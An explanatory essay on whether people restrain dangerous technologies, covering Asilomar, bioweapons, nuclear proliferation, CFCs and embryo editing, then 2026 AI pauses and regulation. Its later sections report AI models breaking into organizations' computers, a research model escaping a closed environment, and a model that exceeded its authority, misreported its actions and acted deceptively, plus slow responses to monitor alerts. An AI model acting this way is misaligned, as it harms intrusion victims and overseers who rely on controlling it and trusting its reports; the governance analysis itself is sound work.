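In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a tumor virus when a colleague warned him that they might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg stopped the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to suspend the riskiest work until a conference could assess it. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

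The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. Some experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

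Scientists gave up little more than time. The field was small, and a laboratory that cheated would have had trouble publishing its results. The NIH funded most of the work and could withdraw the money. Within a few years the dangers turned out to be minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) explained that the researchers raised the alarm themselves, before a permanent opposition could form, and wanted to write the rules before somebody else did. He doubted the same approach would work where people had strong economic interests or irreconcilable ethical views. Commercial interest in gene splicing was only beginning at the time. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the first company to exploit it opened in 1976. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that competing companies can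 stop for decades, although it is good evidence that competing scientists can do so for some months.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, forbids developing or producing biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969. The United States gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and biological weapons are hard to aim.

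The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own program. In his 2014 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the historian Milton Leitenberg described 40 to 50 research and production facilities. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Ken Alibek's estimate that about 70,000 people took part. Alibek was a deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that ran much of the work.

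The convention had no inspectors, and a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for more than a decade. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet program mainly from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in October 1989, according to the University of Maryland (2013).

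Most members seem to have kept their promise, so the convention had some value. But it failed to stop a country that wanted to cheat. More than fifty years later, its members still haven't agreed on inspections. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how diplomats discussed draft paragraphs on compliance and verification in February 2026.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

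In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He imagined a later president facing as many as 25 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Nine countries have them today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

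Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to give alarming numbers, and he was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed. The gap between 25 and nine therefore overstates what diplomacy achieved. Still, countries such as Germany, Japan and Sweden had the skills and money to build a bomb and chose not to.

These countries gave up a powerful deterrent, but many received something in return. The United States protects Germany and Japan, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promises its members help with civilian nuclear power. Cheating is also fairly hard to hide. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, and international inspectors measure stocks of both. The system has sometimes failed. Iraq ran a secret program while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years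 later.

The treaty has done less to restrain countries that already had the bomb. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed countries have 12,187 warheads. The total has fallen since the end of the Cold War, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. If AI followed the same pattern, an agreement might keep most countries from building superintelligence while the leading countries kept working on it.

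### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

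The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs. Governments then tightened it several times, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries got more time, and rich countries gave them money for new equipment. Every country eventually joined. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so refusing to join was costly.

A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. They gave up a profitable product, but those able to develop substitutes could sell them to the same customers. Some of the substitutes were strong greenhouse gases, which governments later had to limit as well.

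Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. The protocol is the most successful of the five cases. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

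### Edited embryos

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. Because the edits were in the germline, the cells that form eggs and sperm, the children could pass them on to their own children.

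In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, a pair of twins. Scientists at a 2015 summit had called such births irresponsible until researchers resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to go ahead. Thousands of laboratories and fertility clinics had the necessary equipment, and nobody was inspecting them. He Jiankui forged an ethics approval, and the public learned of the project only after the twins were born, when a journalist found the trial's records.

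Scientists around the world condemned He, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The three children from his experiments remain the only widely reported births from edited embryos. Most parents lose little from the ban, because doctors can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases. Even the twins could have been protected from their father's HIV without editing. The ban will be harder to maintain if companies learn to make safe edits that parents badly want. Several American start-ups had begun to pursue embryo editing by 2025. Berg expected this kind of commercial pressure to defeat an Asilomar-style agreement.

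### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts has looked for further cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it might do to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three:

- **Cooling the planet artificially.** Spreading particles in the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
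- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules raised the cost of building plants in the United States about tenfold.
- **Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines.** This might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but regulators and ethics boards held it back.

The researchers acknowledge an important weakness in these cases. The benefits would have gone to society as a whole, so it isn't clear that any company or government passed up a large gain of its own. A vaccine maker, for instance, might have sold about as many doses a month later. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much more of the value they create.

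These cases help explain how restraint works. Regulators tend to be cautious because they get the blame for approving something harmful but little credit for approving something useful. Accidents also influence public opinion for decades. Limits on using a technology can slow its development too, because engineers learn by building. When the United States built fewer nuclear plants, it lost the experience that had been making them cheaper.

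A taboo can also collapse quickly. For years, climate scientists avoided research on artificially cooling the planet. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the topic grew more than 20-fold. AI researchers are unlikely to adopt such a taboo now, since many have already built careers in the field.

### Too early to know, too late to change

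David Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control" that applies to any technology. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Cars were one of his examples. In 1908, a government could easily have changed their design or use, but nobody could foresee the smog they would cause. Scientists worked out in the 1950s how exhaust caused smog in Los Angeles, and by then people had built the city around the car.

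Collingridge advised people to spend less effort on prediction and to prefer decisions they can reverse. For example, an AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

The dilemma is not always as severe as it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, identifies three situations in which societies have managed fairly well:

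1. The technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant.
2. A few expert organizations run the dangerous facilities and build in several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power.
3. The danger comes from research, which public agencies can control through funding.

The article puts AI among the technologies that are harder to restrict because they are hard to define. A law against "AI" might cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones, and developers could make small changes to escape it. A limit on the computation used in a training run reduces this problem, because an inspector doesn't have to decide what counts as superintelligence.

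AI also poses the dilemma's problems of acting early and acting late at the same time. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, yet companies, investors and customers already depend on rapid progress in AI.

### Why each side races

Even if everyone understood the danger, each side might still have a reason to continue. The table completes the earlier example of two countries, here called A and B, with a gain of 0 for a country that pauses alone. The first number in each pair is A's gain and the second is B's.

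| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

Now suppose that inspectors always detect racing and an outside authority imposes a penalty of 2.

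| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Pausing is now better whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only some violations, with a chance d, and the penalty is F, pausing is the better choice when:

d × F > 1

Inspectors must catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2, but one in nine is enough if the penalty is 10. The Soviet Union faced almost no chance of detection, so even a severe penalty would have done little to deter it. The Montreal Protocol had good detection, and its limits on trade served as a penalty.

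Someone also has to impose the penalty when both sides cheat. If only a rival that has kept its own promise will impose it, two sides that both race still get 1 each, and neither gains by being the first to stop. Pausing together would also be stable, since a side that raced alone would get 2 instead of 3, but each side would have to trust the other to pause.

### When rivals know too much

Developers can also try to get ahead by neglecting safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

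The choice also depends on enmity, e. At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival builds a safe AI first. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More rivals and more enmity therefore reduce safety. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as the advantage from dropping all precautions.

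| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in every row. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is 10 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 0.75% with two teams to 0.04% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more competitors the winner is less likely to be weak.

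More surprisingly, knowledge adds to the danger. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30% of full precautions, because a rival close behind could otherwise overtake it. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

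This is a problem for inspections, because inspectors who show that a rival has paused may also reveal how far along it is. They could reduce the risk by reporting only whether a developer has broken the rules. Armstrong and colleagues recognize that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Their model leaves out any agreement between the teams and assumes that a team can make its AI perfectly safe by taking full precautions, which no developer can currently do.

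### Which conditions AI meets

Restraint was most successful when people had a good alternative, few actors had to comply, cheating was visible and cheaters paid for it.

| Technology | Good alternative? | Few actors? | Visible cheating? | Penalty? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | No, but the pause was short | Yes | Partly | Loss of funding | All observed the pause |
| Biological weapons | Yes, for nuclear powers | No | Rarely | Weak | Large secret violation |
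| Nuclear weapons | Allies' protection, for some | Few can make the fuel | Usually | Sanctions | Slow spread to nine states |
| CFCs | Yes | Few large producers | Yes | Trade limits | Near-complete end to production |
| Edited embryos | Yes, for most parents | No | Rarely | Prison in some countries | Three widely reported births |
| Superintelligence | Only in part | Yes, for now | Partly | No international one | Undecided |

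AI differs from the successful cases in several ways. Private companies pay for most of the leading research, so a public agency can't stop it by withholding grants, as the NIH could. The possible profits are enormous. A thief can copy a finished model in hours, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium. AI is also dual-use, meaning the same abilities can help or harm. Manufacturers could replace CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but a model's skill at repairing software also helps it attack software. Today's models are a partial alternative to superintelligence, but they may not satisfy companies hoping for much larger gains.

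The best reply is that advanced chips are scarce and traceable. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that governments can track. At present it does, and few companies can make the chips, so training a leading model is more like enriching uranium than growing germs in a hidden laboratory. But the chips have many harmless uses, so having them is a less reliable sign of a dangerous project than having highly enriched uranium, which has few peaceful uses. The sign would become even less reliable if training needed fewer chips, and controls on chips do little once someone has stolen a finished model.

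Even a treaty as effective as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might not be enough for superintelligence. Five more countries have acquired and kept the bomb since Kennedy spoke, though none of them has used it in war. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a treaty would have to stop anyone from ever building one.

Governments can still change some of these conditions. They can't easily make AI less profitable, but they can require developers to register chips, and governments can agree on penalties before anyone cheats. The Montreal Protocol began with a 50% cut and became stricter as substitutes improved. An AI agreement could also begin with modest limits, as long as governments tightened them faster than the technology advanced.

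## Do AI developers and governments slow down when they see danger?

Kaku assumes that people will take precautions once machines become dangerous. This assumption faced a small-scale test in 2026, when AI models broke into the computers of real organizations while people could still switch the models off. Several leading developers chose to stop part of their work in response, usually for a few weeks, and no government made them do so.

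### An ignored letter and a set of promises

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, that month. But the letter warned of dangers that few people had seen for themselves, so its failure is weak evidence about what developers do when a danger is obvious.

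Companies instead wrote policies on how they would respond to dangerous models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Each policy describes levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs at each level. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

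These policies resemble Kaku's plan to install shut-off chips when machines become as smart as monkeys, because people choose a threshold early and act when a machine reaches it. However, a company can rewrite its promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

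There is a reasonable argument for this change, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one get ahead. But according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei has pointed out that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The exception could therefore apply much of the time.

### The incidents and the stops

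KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that changed the debate. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organizations. In August, Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model. In September, after The Wall Street Journal inquired, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

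The table shows the main stops and delays that followed. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Developer and time | What it stopped | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | RL on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
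| Anthropic, summer | Outside security tests and riskier RL | Unauthorized actions by its models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Parts of Astra's development | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Until shortly before release on 3 September, with some small runs held longer |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet from a closed environment | Up to 11 days |
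| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in tests | Canceled the October release |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Meta also delayed a Muse model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

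Anthropic's summer pause was a change of position. It had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if developers followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

### How OpenAI's pauses worked

OpenAI never stopped all its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it continued smaller training runs during the first pause and used some of them to test its safeguards. It moved safety and alignment work into more secure computer systems before moving other research. The precautions required substantial computing power, since monitoring a model took about 20% as much as running it.

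The delay to Astra is better evidence for the optimists, because a rule OpenAI had already written applied before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. The framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

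OpenAI still intended to release Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed that the model had reached the critical level but concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. It began the release two days later. The company itself had assessed the danger, chosen the safeguards and decided that they were enough.

The evidence on that remedy is mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Training may have prevented the kind of failure OpenAI had already seen without making the model safer in other situations.

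In the next incident, people and monitoring software served much like Kaku's shut-off chip. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

The monitoring system raised an alert, but staff were slow to act on it. In August, OpenAI had said that after its most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, they took two and a half hours to stop the run, about five times as long as they should have. The delay mattered little because the model had only reached a chatbot, but a more capable model could do much more in that time.

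OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It used AI agents to look for ways out of its closed environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Most of the affected work stopped for less than 11 days because the wider pause began some time after the first run stopped.

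OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks before the announcement, the public could have believed the pause was still in force. METR and the research group Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

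### A canceled release and a postponed training run

OpenAI went further than a short pause when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported its actions, and OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

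The decision had a commercial cost, because GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent at difficult tasks, which is useful to customers. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The company also said this was not the model in the 20 September incident, so it gave up a planned product because of test results, which is how a safety policy should work. But it continued to develop the Astra line, and Epoch AI later tested a GPT-6.2 version.

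Anthropic's November delay in training a new AI model also came before any known accident, and Amodei said no specific incident had caused it. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, planned to move more than 100 others, and continued small-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and postponed full internal use of one leading model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

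Anthropic also had a business reason to delay. It said in the filing for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October that it wanted better protection against theft of its models and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Preventing theft protects the public from a stolen model, but also protects the company's most valuable property. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop when only the public would benefit.

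Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when pretraining begins. It argues that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the company kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's first call to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 appeared ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI likewise published warnings about the pace of AI only days after it began releasing Astra.

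Anthropic had already made a larger sacrifice that year. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. That delay began in the same month that Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. The company therefore showed restraint despite weakening its promise, but it did so entirely by choice.

Investors have not yet punished such delays. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors, but its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the November delay. Some index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors like pauses.

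None of these stops was long enough to change the overall pace of AI progress much. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown about 6% during an 11-day halt in all progress and about 27% during a six-week one. The actual effect was probably smaller, because each company stopped only some of its work and its rivals continued. METR found that the speed of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled during a year that included the summer pause.

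### What the United States government did

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. On 14 September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Later that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

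House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed emergency regulation, arguing that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI. The administration had introduced a security review of advanced models in August, but it was voluntary for companies, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump encouraged the companies to practice "self-policing", an arrangement Kaku had wanted in 2023. An audit may still reveal a problem, but the company can ignore the result.

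Trump was more cooperative with China than his remarks about the race suggest. He and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. The United States then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. These talks don't limit what either country may build, but they could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident and might later lead to an agreement on inspections.

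### Which rules are binding

The strongest binding rules are in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. It can demand information, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine it up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly concerns models offered in Europe, so the Commission has less control over a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory, where self-improvement would probably begin.

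Some American states have also passed laws. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and Illinois has passed a law on audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

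These laws would make it harder to hide an incident for months, but they mostly require disclosure rather than restraint. The fines are also small for the largest developers. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its IPO, 27,000 times New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation. A company that expected a large advantage from breaking the rules would probably worry more about its reputation or a lawsuit than about the fine.

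Local officials can investigate companies even when they can't regulate them effectively. On 5 October, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council. The council had also subpoenaed Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, but the company didn't attend, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, criticized the industry's reliance on voluntary safeguards.

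### Warnings from the companies and the reaction in Congress

In September, employees' warnings had a more immediate effect on Congress than the earlier break-ins. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Within days, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

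The strictest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new agency to oversee the technology. A bipartisan House bill, closer to Kaku's remedy, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Trump had earlier said he favored such "kill switches", so this idea may have a better chance than a ban.

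In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of a system that improves itself. He urged the industry to leave its "default path" and to question the assumption that superintelligence was inevitable, according to Common Dreams.

Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to do the same. The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Fithian wanted developers to stop training new leading models immediately while governments negotiated with China.

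By early December, Congress had not agreed on what an AI law should do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers were considering safety standards, independent testing, incident reports and shut-off requirements. They hadn't decided whether federal rules should override state laws. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

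Public opinion may make a veto politically riskier. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all development of leading models. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give the slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

### Two readings of the year

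An optimist can fairly say that warnings led developers to show restraint. Machines caused limited harm while people could still stop them, and developers responded within weeks, much faster than the roughly forty years American states took to respond effectively to factory accidents. OpenAI also canceled a product because of its test results, and Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for another accident.

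Sceptics can fairly object that the restraint was brief and voluntary. The objection that it came too late to prevent the first harm is only partly correct. The delay to Astra, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay all came before the models involved were known to have harmed anyone, but they followed the Hugging Face incident, and the companies might have been less cautious without it.

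The sceptic's reading fits the evidence better as a prediction about a more dangerous stage. In 2026, a developer could usually investigate an incident, repair its systems and continue within weeks. Stopping would be much harder if the repair took years and a rival was close behind, and Anthropic's revised policy allows the company to continue in that situation. If the first serious accident were irreversible, even an immediate response would come too late.

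How much developers need to slow down depends on how long safety research takes. Amodei thought that as little as one extra year could greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic's six-week delay is about a ninth of that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that developers need to slow down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.
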